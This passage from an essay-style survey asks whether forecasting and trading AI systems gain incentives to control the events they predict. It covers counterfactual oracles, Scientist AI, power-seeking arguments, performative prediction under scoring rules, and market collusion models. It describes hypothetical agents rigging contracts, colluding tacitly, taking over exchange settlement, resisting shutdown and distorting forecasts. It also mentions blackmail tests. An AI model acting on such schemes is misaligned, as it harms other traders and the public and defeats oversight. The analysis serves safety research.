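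Drift is still much weaker than the behaviour in the argument for danger. It happens only if people or machines react to the forecasts, and it gives the forecaster no reason to acquire money or resist being switched off.

### Two designs that cut the path

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose to reward a forecaster only when nobody reads its answer. Their design is for an oracle, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. Each time it answers, there is a small chance that the answer will stay hidden. If it does, an automated system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle a score. Otherwise the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer. The reward is:

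*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *F* is the true value of the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. The oracle maximises its expected reward by giving the average value of *F* in cases where nobody sees the answer. Readers' reactions can't earn it anything, because it receives a reward of zero before they see the answer.

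Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network on 26 of their invented companies. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. For the company that would make 6 without a forecast, the right hidden answer is 6, although publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. Users therefore give up some accuracy to get a forecast that doesn't depend on its own influence. People who ask about future risks may be happy with that. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that they want to avoid the predicted harm.

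The design has practical limits. The oracle learns only from the occasional hidden answers, and it can answer only questions that an automated system can check. If someone asks whether a medical treatment works and the answer stays hidden, somebody still has to test the treatment. After hiding one oracle's answer, the operators must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The automated scorer has to resist manipulation, just as a prediction market needs a reliable settlement source. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

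None of this applies easily to a trader, because its orders have to reach the market to earn anything. A firm could ask an oracle for probabilities and let its staff do the trading, but then the staff would hold the bets and have the incentive to control the outcomes.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader design called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories to explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Developers would train the system towards the correct probabilities given the data, using an objective that doesn't depend on how it interacts with the world. The system would resemble the model fitted to past data, but could answer questions about almost anything.

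Users could ask the AI to forecast events in a world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. This is meant to prevent self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes the result. A second copy of the AI could also check an answer before release and withhold it if publishing it would, for instance, influence an election.

Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power makes agents more dangerous but would make this system safer, because its answers would come closer to the single correct solution. The guarantee holds only with infinite computing power, and they accept that a real system could still behave unexpectedly. They propose margins of error and further checks to deal with this.

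Bengio and colleagues also warn that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. In a market, a short program could query Scientist AI for the trade that would most increase a fund's wealth over ten years, place that trade, and repeat the query the next day. The program and the predictor together would be a long-term market agent, even though the predictor's training objective had not changed. Developers therefore have to examine the objective of the whole system as well as that of the model inside it. Bengio and colleagues would rely on technical safeguards, security and law to prevent such misuse.

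### Commercial pressure and learned behaviour

Even if safe forecasters are possible, firms may prefer to build other kinds of AI. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between AI companies, and between countries, favours systems that are more autonomous and pursue goals more actively. They see global coordination as the only solution, and hope it will be easier if safer systems can provide many of the same benefits. Markets add to the pressure because a forecast earns nothing until someone trades on it, and a firm that waits for a person to approve every order may lose the opportunity to a faster rival.

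This pressure favours autonomy more clearly than it favours long horizons. A firm can score a trading system on thousands of closed positions in a week, but must wait ten years to score one attempt at maximising ten-year wealth. Market agents with long horizons may be more likely to come from instructions, such as when a client tells a language model to build up a fund over several years. The model's objective then depends on how it interprets the instruction and on its earlier training.

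An objective can also reward behaviour that a model never learns. Everitt and colleagues define incentives in terms of optimal policies, which training doesn't always find. A trading model that has never encountered a snow gauge, and can't reason about one, won't learn to tamper with it, however profitable that would be. John_Maxwell similarly argues that a training algorithm can increase a forecaster's accuracy without producing a forecaster that tries to increase it. Experiments on hidden incentives can show how often models learn to act on them.

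A system may also learn to seek control even when its objective gives it no reason to. Bengio and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a different goal from the intended one but behaves as intended during training because both goals lead to the same behaviour there. In Demski's story, part of the Predict-O-Matic has learned to think strategically. The learning algorithm keeps that part because its information is useful, but the part sometimes distorts the forecasts for its own purposes. Kosoy raises the same possibility for a predictor that weighs many hypotheses, one of which may act like an agent. That hypothesis could gain credibility through correct predictions and then make one that served its own goals and did irreversible harm. A diagram drawn from the developers' chosen objective would not reveal either problem.

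## The case that costs, rivals and weak premises defeat the argument

The argument for danger moves from what would help an agent to what the agent would do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

- Some things, such as money and power, would improve the chances of reaching a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
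- They would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The danger argument requires the last claim, but Thorstad thinks the leading defences of that claim establish only a weaker one. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to rob the bank because nothing in its goal counts against doing so. Whether a market agent would try to control outcomes therefore depends largely on whether it cares about anything besides its score.

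Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without destroying every competitor, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

Thorstad expects advanced systems to have scruples of this kind, partly because language models already understand moral reasons well. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible that gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same aim and asked whether it would do this. It refused and explained why doing so would be wrong.

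A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about how a system would act after long training for profit. In the shutdown and blackmail tests that Hadfield and Koh cite, language models behaved badly despite what they had learned about human morality. The question was also extreme, and a model that refuses to give everybody cancer might still buy Bitcoin ten seconds before a contract closes. Thorstad's objection concerns catastrophe and does little to weaken the claims about occasional and systematic control.

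### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad also doubts that the theorems of Turner and colleagues support the claim about catastrophe. The theorems show that many agents would avoid being switched off. This might explain how an agent already trying to disempower people could keep running, but not why it would want to disempower them. "Power" in the theorems means being well placed to reach one's goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek that too.

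Thorstad then replaces shutdown in the model with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter and move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then make dangerous agents harmless by teaching them about Dreamland. Thorstad sympathises with the objection that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike and wouldn't care how many there were. But that objection also undermines the conclusion about shutdown, which came from counting states in the same way.

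Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone with those two values swapped could exist, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Upbringing makes some values far more likely than others, and he expects reasonably good training to do the same for AI.

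Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of what Thorstad attacks. If we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, he argues, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the possibility of scruples shouldn't change whether we expect most agents to lean toward seeking power. He also says a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". The two philosophers differ mainly over how much we can infer about what an agent wants from its training. Tarsney leaves that question open, and says future agents may predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

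### When power predicts behaviour

In his own model, Tarsney treats a choice as selecting a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes, but otherwise treats its goals as randomly generated.

Such an agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers every lottery another position does and some extra ones. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that position. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power could extend an agent's choices in this way, although he admits this is an idealisation.

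Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and he proves that no ranking by power can then predict every choice. A small version of his example has four possible outcomes. The agent can rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely, or it can raise one of them to a 50% chance, leaving the others at one in six each. The best expected utility from each option depends on how easily the agent is satisfied:

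| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

A trading agent that mainly has to avoid bankruptcy resembles the first of these, and one that has to turn $100,000 into $1 million or fail resembles the second. The claim that both want power isn't enough to predict which option each would take.

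An agent's behavior is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Such power would be useful for nearly any goal, and an agent might accept large sacrifices or risks to get it. But in a world with many powerful parties, seeking power is usually risky and means giving up other things, so Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do. A trading bot with a $50,000 account is in the second situation.

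### Whether random goals favour power at all

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that a useful means isn't always worth pursuing, because that depends on what the agent would have to give up, its chance of success and the alternatives. Being a billionaire might help him reach his goals, he writes, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

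Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and asks which choices would be rational for it. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

One reply to Gallow is that he compares complete plans when he should compare opening moves. Even if any two million-step plans are equally likely to suit an agent with random desires, most of the best plans might begin by acquiring better tools. Asked about a case like this, Gallow said that there are two opposing biases. An early step that opens up options begins more plans, which favours that step, but those plans are less predictable, which counts against them. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in that case.

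The bias towards keeping one's desires is relevant to the premise that an agent would resist people who might change its objective, which philosophers also dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### When the goal is profit

Much of this debate is about agents with unknown goals, but a market agent that really adopts the goal of profit wants money by definition. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For a profit-maximiser, the simple account is that an action promotes the goal if it raises expected profit.

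If we know an agent's goal, we also know what it counts as a cost. Gallow warns against assuming that a superintelligence would acquire resources at little cost, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want, and we don't know what it wants. A pure profit-maximiser counts fees, fines, lost capital and missed trades as costs. It doesn't count long working hours, and it counts harm to other people only if the harm loses it money. So the billionaire example is much less reassuring about this agent than about a person.

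However, political influence, control over an exchange and protection from shutdown are only means to profit. Suppose an agent has $1 million and can expect to turn it into $1.08 million in a year of honest trading. It could instead try to take secret control of an exchange's settlement system. If it succeeds, it will have $20 million, and if it fails, the authorities will seize everything. The attempt has a higher expected return than honest trading only if its chance of success is above 5.4%.

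Whether an agent gambles on power also depends on its objective. If developers score the agent on the logarithm of its wealth, it will refuse the gamble unless success is certain, because ending with nothing scores minus infinity. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks (2023)* argues that agents with ambitious goals and little supervision may be especially likely to seek power. An agent told to earn as much as it can has more reason to gamble on power than one told to earn $10,000 and stop.

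Thorstad's objection applies differently depending on how a trading system was trained. Training a system only to make profits gives it no reason to care about fairness. A language model told to make money has other values from its earlier training, so profit is one of several goals.

### Rivals who bet the other way

A trader who pushes a price away from an event's true probability gives others a chance to profit by pushing it back. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening, and she buys contracts that pay $1 if it does until the price reaches $0.60. Anyone who sells to her at that price can expect to gain 20 cents per contract at her expense. Their total expected profit grows with the number of contracts she buys.

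This restraint can fail completely if she changes the event. Suppose she then raises its chance to 70%. The people who sold to her at $0.60 now lose 10 cents per contract on average. They thought they were correcting a false price, but by selling to her they made her interference worthwhile.

If other traders suspect that a trader plans to make an event more likely, they can refuse to sell to her or buy the same contracts themselves. Either response raises the price she has to pay. Suppose each contract pays $1 if the event happens, and raising its chance to 70% costs her $1,000. At $0.40 per contract, she expects to gain 30 cents on each and needs just over 3,333 to make a profit. At an average price of $0.65, she expects to gain only 5 cents on each and needs more than 20,000, which she may not find in a small market. But the traders who bought alongside her now also want the event to happen.

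The other part of the objection is that rivals hold opposite positions. Every "yes" contract has a "no" contract on the other side, so when the event's probability changes, one side loses what the other gains. Those who would lose have a reason to work against a trader who tries to cause that change, as they do in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model.

These opposing incentives are equal only in total. Suppose one trader holds 10,000 "yes" contracts, and 100 people hold 100 "no" contracts each. Raising the chance of "yes" by 30 percentage points is worth $3,000 to her and costs each of them $30. Even if one of them could undo her work for $1,000, nobody would pay that to save $30, and the group would have to notice what she was doing and organise before the contract closed. The likely manipulators of Bitcoin contracts that Dai and colleagues identified fit this pattern, since their profits came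 mostly from small bettors.

One large rival holding all 10,000 "no" contracts would have a reason to fight back. That might protect the rival's money, but it wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else. For example, a match would still be unfair if two agents pressured the same referee. Some events are also much easier to cause than to prevent. One person can set fire to a warehouse, while a rival would have to guard the building to prevent it.

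Two agents on opposite sides of a contract can't both gain from rigging it, but they need not remain rivals. They could buy the same side, share the cost of controlling the outcome and take the other traders' money. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level by themselves. They accept that competition can lead to cooperation that benefits everyone, but only under conditions such as repeated dealings between partners who can identify and punish each other. They argue that AI systems often operate anonymously or through intermediaries, which makes punishment harder.

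Rivals are a better defence against a bid for power than against a rigged bet. An agent that tried to take over an exchange would face opposition from the exchange's owners, its regulators and every trader with money there, and many of them would have far more than $30 at stake. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict little in such a world, but these conditions last only while no agent is far ahead of the others.

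### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Predictions can fail when people respond to them. In his 2026 essay on oracles in capital markets, Levmore describes a teacher who warns a student that he is likely to fail an exam. The student studies harder and passes, and the teacher looks like a poor judge. Markets rarely respond to a single fund manager's predictions, but they do respond to those of someone as famous as the investor Warren Buffett.

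Levmore imagines Buffett avoiding private equity, the business of investing in companies whose shares don't trade publicly, because he thinks it is overvalued. Other investors follow him and take their money out. With less to invest, private equity firms choose only their best prospects. Their rate of return rises, so Buffett's pessimism helps to prove him wrong. Levmore concedes that this is hard to test, and he expects the effect to disappear as investors see it happen repeatedly.

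A market agent would lose money by ignoring these reactions, but one that understood them could profit from them. Suppose a contract on whether a hospital will run out of beds costs $0.50 on either side. The agent buys "no" and then publishes a convincing warning of a shortage. The hospital opens another ward, the beds don't run out, and the agent collects $1 per contract. Like the Ebola forecast, the warning defeats itself, but the agent profits because it bet against its own forecast. It has controlled the outcome just by publishing a forecast, and in this case the patients benefit.

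Other people's reactions to a trade can also stop an agent that wants to cause harm. If someone suddenly buys thousands of contracts that pay out if a particular warehouse catches fire, the rise in the price may lead the owner to hire guards. This protection works only if people can see the trades, work out what they mean and act in time, which nobody can do in the last seconds of a five-minute Bitcoin contract.

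### Success that depends on everyone else

Trivedi and colleagues generalise the problem. Developers usually train and test an AI system as if the world would stay the same after they release it. The researchers call this approach solipsistic, because it treats other people and machines as part of the scenery. In a Markov decision process, *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, is fixed. Once others observe the system's policy π and adapt to it, the probabilities depend on that policy:

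*P*<sub>π</sub>(*s′* | *s*, *a*) ≠ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*)

A strategy that earned $1,000 a day on past prices may therefore earn nothing once other traders have noticed it. Trivedi and colleagues call such optimisation self-undermining because the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change the behaviour that produced it. The system's performance then depends on the strategies that all the participants settle on, and none of them can secure a good result just by optimising harder.

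Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a more capable agent would struggle to model the others' reactions, because the release of a powerful system creates situations with no precedent in its data, others may change their behaviour because they expect to be predicted, and the possible combinations of responses quickly become too many to compute. They add that open societies need people to be able to contest important decisions, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't make it legitimate for one system to decide for everyone.

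Legitimacy is a reason for people to reject such a system, but it won't restrain an agent that cares only about profit. The limits on prediction are a more serious obstacle to an agent with a ten-year plan to take over markets, because it would have to predict how thousands of people, firms and regulators would react. An agent that wants to rig one bet has to predict only a few reactions, and it can move on when the opportunity closes. If Dai and colleagues are right about the Bitcoin contracts, other traders adapted too slowly to stop the manipulators from making millions.

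Trivedi and colleagues do not offer their argument as reassurance either, because they think greater capability can make the reactions sharper, and systems that each follow their instructions perfectly can still do damage together. In one of their scenarios, rival AI booking services reserve restaurant tables that nobody will use, and the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. The restaurants are then fully booked but partly empty, although no system sought power over anyone.

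One proposed remedy is to use prediction markets to tie an AI system's training to real events instead of a measure that the system can game. Its proponents recognise that predictions will still affect those events. But an agent that can change the event, or the source used to settle the market, can earn the reward without forecasting well.

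## Whether rewarding accuracy also rewards changing the event

An accuracy score compares a forecast with what happened, so it is the same whether the forecaster foresaw the event or caused it. One widely used score is the Brier loss, which forecasters try to keep low. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% has a loss of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

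### What the Brier loss rewards

If a forecaster announces a probability *p* for an event whose real probability is *f*, the expected loss is:

*f*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*)*p*² = *f* − 2*fp* + *p*²

When the forecast can't affect the event, *f* is fixed and the Brier loss is strictly proper, meaning that the honest forecast, *p* = *f*, has a lower expected loss than any other. The honest forecast still has an expected loss of *f*(1 − *f*), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance, so some events are easier to score well on than others. This does no harm as long as the forecaster can't make a hard event easier to predict.

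When people react to the forecast *p*, the event's probability *f* depends on *p* and becomes *f*(*p*). An honest forecast is then a fixed point, where *p* = *f*(*p*). The table shows two worked cases.

| | Weak influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|
| Event's probability after forecast *p* | 0.2 + 0.4*p* | 0.1 + 0.8*p* |
| Honest forecast | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss if honest | 0.222 | 0.25 |
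| Forecast with the lowest loss | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Expected loss of that forecast | 0.200 | 0.10 |
| Event's probability after that forecast | 0.2 | 0.1 or 0.9 |

With weak influence, the expected loss simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2*p*², so the best forecast is zero, even though the event still has a one in five chance of happening. The false forecast lowers the expected loss because it makes the event less likely, and an unlikely event is easier to score well on.

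When the forecast strongly influences the event, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.6*p* − 0.6*p*², and the honest forecast of 0.5 has the highest expected loss. Announcing 0 or 1 instead cuts that loss by 60% and changes the event's probability to 10% or 90%, respectively. These two forecasts have the same expected loss, so a forecaster who cares only about the score has no reason to prefer either, even if the event is a war.

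Rewarding an AI for accuracy gives it a reason to prefer predictable outcomes, whether or not they are good for people. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the paper's formula for how the forecast affects the chance of a run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each match the true probability once readers have reacted, so an honest forecaster could keep the risk at 10%. Applying the Brier loss, a measure of forecast error, to the same formula gives an expected loss of 0.09 for the honest forecasts of 10% and 90%. Announcing that a run is certain makes it 94.6% likely and has an expected loss of only 0.054, the lowest possible, so an AI that cared only about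 its Brier loss would make that forecast and probably cause a run.

Other scoring rules don't remove the problem. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened, so the penalty for being certain and wrong is unlimited. When the forecaster has strong influence over the event, the best forecast under this rule is about 4% or 96%, instead of 0% or 100%, and the event's chance becomes about 13% or 87%.

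### How far the best forecast can be from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability between 0 and 1 as the honest answer, people could react to forecasts in a way that makes a dishonest forecast score better. This is true even if their reactions dampen the forecast's influence, so that exactly one honest answer exists.

They also show that these cases are normal. If the reactions come from a smooth random distribution, a best forecast strictly between the extremes is almost never honest. The Brier loss shows why. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives a condition that any such best forecast must meet:

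*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f′*(*p*) × (*p* − 0.5)

Here *f′*(*p*) is the forecast's influence, or how many percentage points the event's probability moves for each point the forecast moves. The left side is the error, which is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or is exactly 50%. Otherwise, when influence is positive, the best forecast is further from 50% than the event's probability is.

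Suppose a forecaster has an influence of 0.2, so that a forecast of p gives the event a probability of 0.24 + 0.2p. The honest forecast is 30%, but the forecast with the lowest expected loss is about 23%, which gives the event a 29% chance. The lower forecast reduces the expected loss only slightly, from 0.2100 to 0.2073. A system that optimised perfectly would choose it, but in a real training process such a small gain might be lost in the noise. When influence is strong, the gain is more than fifty times larger.

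For the Brier loss and two outcomes, the error can't exceed half the influence *L*. If *L* is below 1, the forecast can't differ from the honest one by more than *L*/(2(1 − *L*)). The weak-influence case reaches both limits, with an error of 20 percentage points and a forecast 33 points below the honest one.

The largest possible error shrinks as influence rises above 0.5. In the strong-influence case, the forecast is 50 points from the honest one, but its error is only 10 points. A forecaster with great influence can make an extreme forecast nearly true, so a record of accuracy is weak evidence that it isn't changing events.

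The forecast's error is at most its influence on the event multiplied by a ratio, which is how much the forecaster can gain by shifting the event divided by how much it loses by misreporting. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can make this ratio as small as they like with a scoring rule whose stakes rise exponentially with the forecast probability. Such a rule is impractical, because a sponsor might have to pay a human expert millions of dollars near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. They prove that any rule with the same guarantee has this drawback. When several forecasts would come true, as with the bank, such a rule also favours either the highest or the lowest of them.

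With three or more outcomes, even extreme stakes can't guarantee accurate forecasts. When a forecast has only a small influence on the outcome, the lowest limit on error that any scoring rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. The researchers also ran simulations with five outcomes and 1,000 randomly generated patterns of reaction, of which 948 finished in time. On average, the forecast with the best Brier score missed the true probabilities by 0.10, measured as a distance across all five outcomes. These were toy models with linear reactions, so they don't show how large the errors would be for a central bank's inflation forecast.

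### Optimal forecasts and stable forecasts

The term "performative prediction" comes from a 2020 paper of that name by Perdomo and colleagues, who studied machine-learning models in general. In their framework, the data used to score a model can depend on the model itself. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it produces. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produces. For a single probability scored by a strictly proper rule, a stable forecast is the same as a fixed point.

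Repeated retraining can bring a forecaster to the stable forecast even when deliberately optimising the same scoring formula would move it away. In the strong-influence case, retraining gradually moves a forecaster that starts at 90% down to about 50%, the honest forecast. But 50% is the worst forecast for an optimiser, which, unlike the retrained forecaster, counts its effect on the event as a benefit.

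This gives a more exact form to the earlier dispute over the Predict-O-Matic, where much depended on whether training used fixed data or live results. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a system might start to exploit its influence without anyone intending it:

- It searches over possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score.
- Developers or markets keep the forecasters with the best records, which favours those whose influence helped them.
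- A habit learned on historical data carries over to a setting where forecasts do change outcomes.
- Developers build the system by some method other than the usual gradual adjustment.

Economic competition belongs to the second group. A firm that retrains its models honestly but keeps only the most accurate of a hundred each year could accidentally select for models that influence the events they predict.

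Oesterheld and colleagues also find that if every trader has a small weight in a prediction market, the equilibrium price lies close to a fixed point, because no trader can shift the event much by shifting the price. This is reassuring, but it covers only influence that works through the forecast. A trader with a small account can still tamper with the outcome directly, for example by putting snow in a gauge.

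### Turning a score into a trading profit

Some prediction markets pay traders with the same formulas. In a market scoring rule, which Robin Hanson introduced, an automated dealer posts a price and anyone may change it. A trader who changes it receives the improvement in the score from the old price to the new one. Under the Brier rule, with *o* for the result, the profit is:

(*o* − old)² − (*o* − new)² = 2(new − old) × (*o* − average of old and new)

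The right side is the profit on an ordinary bet. Moving the price from $0.50 to $0.75 amounts to buying half a contract at an average price of $0.625. The dealer can multiply the stakes by 1,000 to make the bet worthwhile.

A trader who moves the price from *old* to the event's true probability *q* expects to earn (*q* − *old*)², so larger price moves earn more. If the price is 5%, a trader who makes the event 95% likely can expect to earn 0.81. A forecaster scored on the Brier loss would gain nothing from the same change, because honest forecasts of 5% and 95% have the same expected loss. Traders therefore have the incentive to cause upsets that Demski described.

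### Bettors who work on the project they bet on

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, employees bet on whether a project will finish on time. They start with different opinions and receive private hints. Each then chooses how much to bet and how hard to work for or against the project. Each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. The employees dislike risk, take the market price as given, and know that others may interfere.

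In equilibrium, the price already allows for all the expected effort, but employees who hold bets still gain by making it. How hard each one pushes follows from a short formula:

cost of the last unit of effort = (own belief − price) / aversion to risk

Employees work for the project if the probability they give it is above the market price, and against it if that probability is below the price. Imagine two equally cautious employees, an optimist who ends up believing the project has a 40% chance of success and a pessimist who ends up at 10%. In the model, the price is about 21%. The optimist is 19 points from the price and the pessimist is 11, so the optimist works harder for the project than the pessimist works against it, and the project becomes somewhat more likely to succeed. The gaps differ because effort changes the odds by a given factor, and the same factor moves a probability further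 when it starts near 50%.

With two such traders, the net push is always towards 50%, but never enough to carry the price past it. This helps projects that look likely to fail and hurts those that look likely to succeed. A forecaster with positive influence who is rewarded by a Brier score pushes the other way, towards certainty. The direction in which rewarding prediction pushes events therefore depends on who else is betting and how the payment works.

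In their model, Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that nobody tries to move the price, so that they can study outcome control separately from price manipulation. They admit this may be unrealistic. The assumption fits an office market with many small bettors better than a market with one large trading agent.

### Alice and Bob

Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016), study traders who do think about the price. Their two players, Alice and Bob, bet on an outcome that they themselves decide. The game runs as follows:

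1. Alice and Bob each receive a private signal, 0 or 1, about the quality of something, such as a university instructor.
2. The market opens at $0.50, with a market scoring rule as the dealer. Alice trades first and moves the price.
3. Bob may or may not turn up. If he does, he sees Alice's price and moves it again.
4. Both vote 0 or 1. The contract pays the average of the votes, which is $0, $0.50 or $1.

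If Bob doesn't trade, he votes according to his signal. Otherwise, both players do whatever pays best.

We can solve the game backwards, starting with the votes. If Alice has raised the price, she profits from a high result, so she will vote 1 whatever her signal was, and Bob knows this. If he also votes 1, the contract pays $1, and he earns (1 − Alice's price)² under the Brier rule by moving the price to $1. If he votes 0, the contract pays $0.50, and he earns (Alice's price − 0.5)² by moving the price to $0.50. The two profits are equal when Alice's price is $0.75, and below that he votes 1 too.

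Alice does best by raising the price to exactly $0.75, the highest level at which Bob will still cooperate. He then moves it to $1, and both vote 1. Alice earns 0.1875 and Bob 0.0625, and their combined profit is the most the dealer can lose. They have never spoken to each other, and their votes may contradict both their signals.

Alice reveals what she knows only if Bob is very unlikely to trade. Suppose her signal leads her to think there is a 75% chance that Bob's signal is a 1. If he has more than about a 5% chance of trading, she sets the collusive price of $0.75. If his chance is lower, she expects him to vote honestly, and her price becomes a real estimate of the result.

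An observer who checked only accuracy could miss that the traders manipulated the outcome. When both players collude, the final price and the contract's payout are both $1, so the market appears perfectly accurate. Outsiders can learn almost nothing about the instructor from the price before Bob arrives.

In the shorter 2014 version of their paper, Chakraborty and Das presented the two-player game as a way to study the worst case. People with a small effect on the outcome have little to gain by changing it. If there are also voters who don't trade, Alice and Bob control less of the result, and Bob's choices can again reveal his signal. The 2016 paper also points to a real market with similar incentives, the platform Augur, where people called reporters voted on how contracts settled and could bet on the same contracts.

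The strategy matters for AI agents mainly because Alice and Bob can follow it without an agreement. Each only has to work out what the other will do, which should be easier for two copies of the same AI model than for two strangers. The theoretical model doesn't establish that real AI systems would find this strategy, and it assumes that Alice and Bob hold an unusually large share of the vote.

### Paying people not to cause harm

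One fix changes what the forecaster earns from each outcome and leaves the forecast alone. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, were concerned that a market on terrorist attacks might reward terrorism and that a company's market on a product launch might reward sabotage. They describe all the proper scoring rules that are "principal-aligned", meaning that the rules never make it profitable to harm the principal, the person or organisation paying for the forecasts.

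A fixed penalty can remove the incentive to cause a predicted event. A forecaster who has announced a 90% chance of an attack would have a Brier loss of 0.01 if it happened and 0.81 if it didn't, so causing the attack would reduce the loss by 0.80. If every forecaster also received a penalty of 1 whenever an attack happened, causing one would instead increase this forecaster's loss by 0.20. The penalty removes the incentive for any forecast, because the largest possible reduction in Brier loss is 1, for a forecast of 100%. It also doesn't affect the incentive to forecast honestly, because it doesn't depend on anyone's forecast.

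Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, apply a close relative of this idea to software projects. A worker shares information about how long a task will take, a manager announces a forecast, and the worker then does the task. If the company rewards only accuracy, a worker who could finish in four days will wait until the sixth to match a six-day forecast. For tasks of up to ten days, one score in the family they derive is:

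200 − (days taken − forecast)² − days taken × (20 − days taken)

Finishing in four days scores 132, and waiting for the sixth scores 116. An honest forecast of the average is still best, because the last term doesn't contain the forecast.

A scoring scheme that works on two people separately can fail when they collude. Bacon and colleagues describe a worker who earns more when the forecast completion date is later and the work is quicker, and a manager who earns more when the forecast is accurate. The worker alone has no reason to work slowly, but the two can agree to forecast eight days instead of six and have the worker take all eight. This raises the worker's score by two and leaves the manager's score unchanged. To prevent this, Bacon and colleagues also require that the pair's combined score never rise when the work takes longer.

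These repairs are expensive. Shi and colleagues prove that with *n* forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism costs, in the worst case, *n* times as much as one that isn't aligned, up to a constant factor. The charge on attacks suggests a reason, since any one of 1,000 forecasters might cause the attack and so each must face the whole charge. Few would take part unless the sponsor paid them enough to accept it. Under an ordinary market scoring rule, by contrast, the sponsor pays only for the total improvement in the price, however many people contribute.

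The sponsor also has to know which outcomes are harmful and how harmful they are. Shi and colleagues extend their results to sponsors who are unsure of this and to forecasters who can take only certain actions, and find a similar overpayment. The judgement is easy for a bank run, but for an AI system that forecasts thousands of social and economic events, the sponsor would in effect have to write down what people value.

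A charge also doesn't make forecasts honest if the forecasts influence the event. In the strong-influence case, a charge of 1 on the event leads the forecaster to announce 0%, after which the event has a 10% chance. The charge removes the incentive to push the probability up to 90%, but the forecast is still false. Where warnings prevent harm, the charge can reward exaggeration. If a forecast of *p* makes the event's probability 0.5 − 0.4*p*, the honest forecast is about 36%, but a forecaster facing the charge would announce 50%, after which the probability is 30%. A health agency might accept a false forecast in exchange for the lower risk, but people who needed the true figure would not get it.

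On an exchange where traders bet against one another, this kind of alignment isn't possible for every trader, because a charge large enough to remove a buyer's incentive to change the event would also cancel the buyer's bet.

### Making forecasters compete

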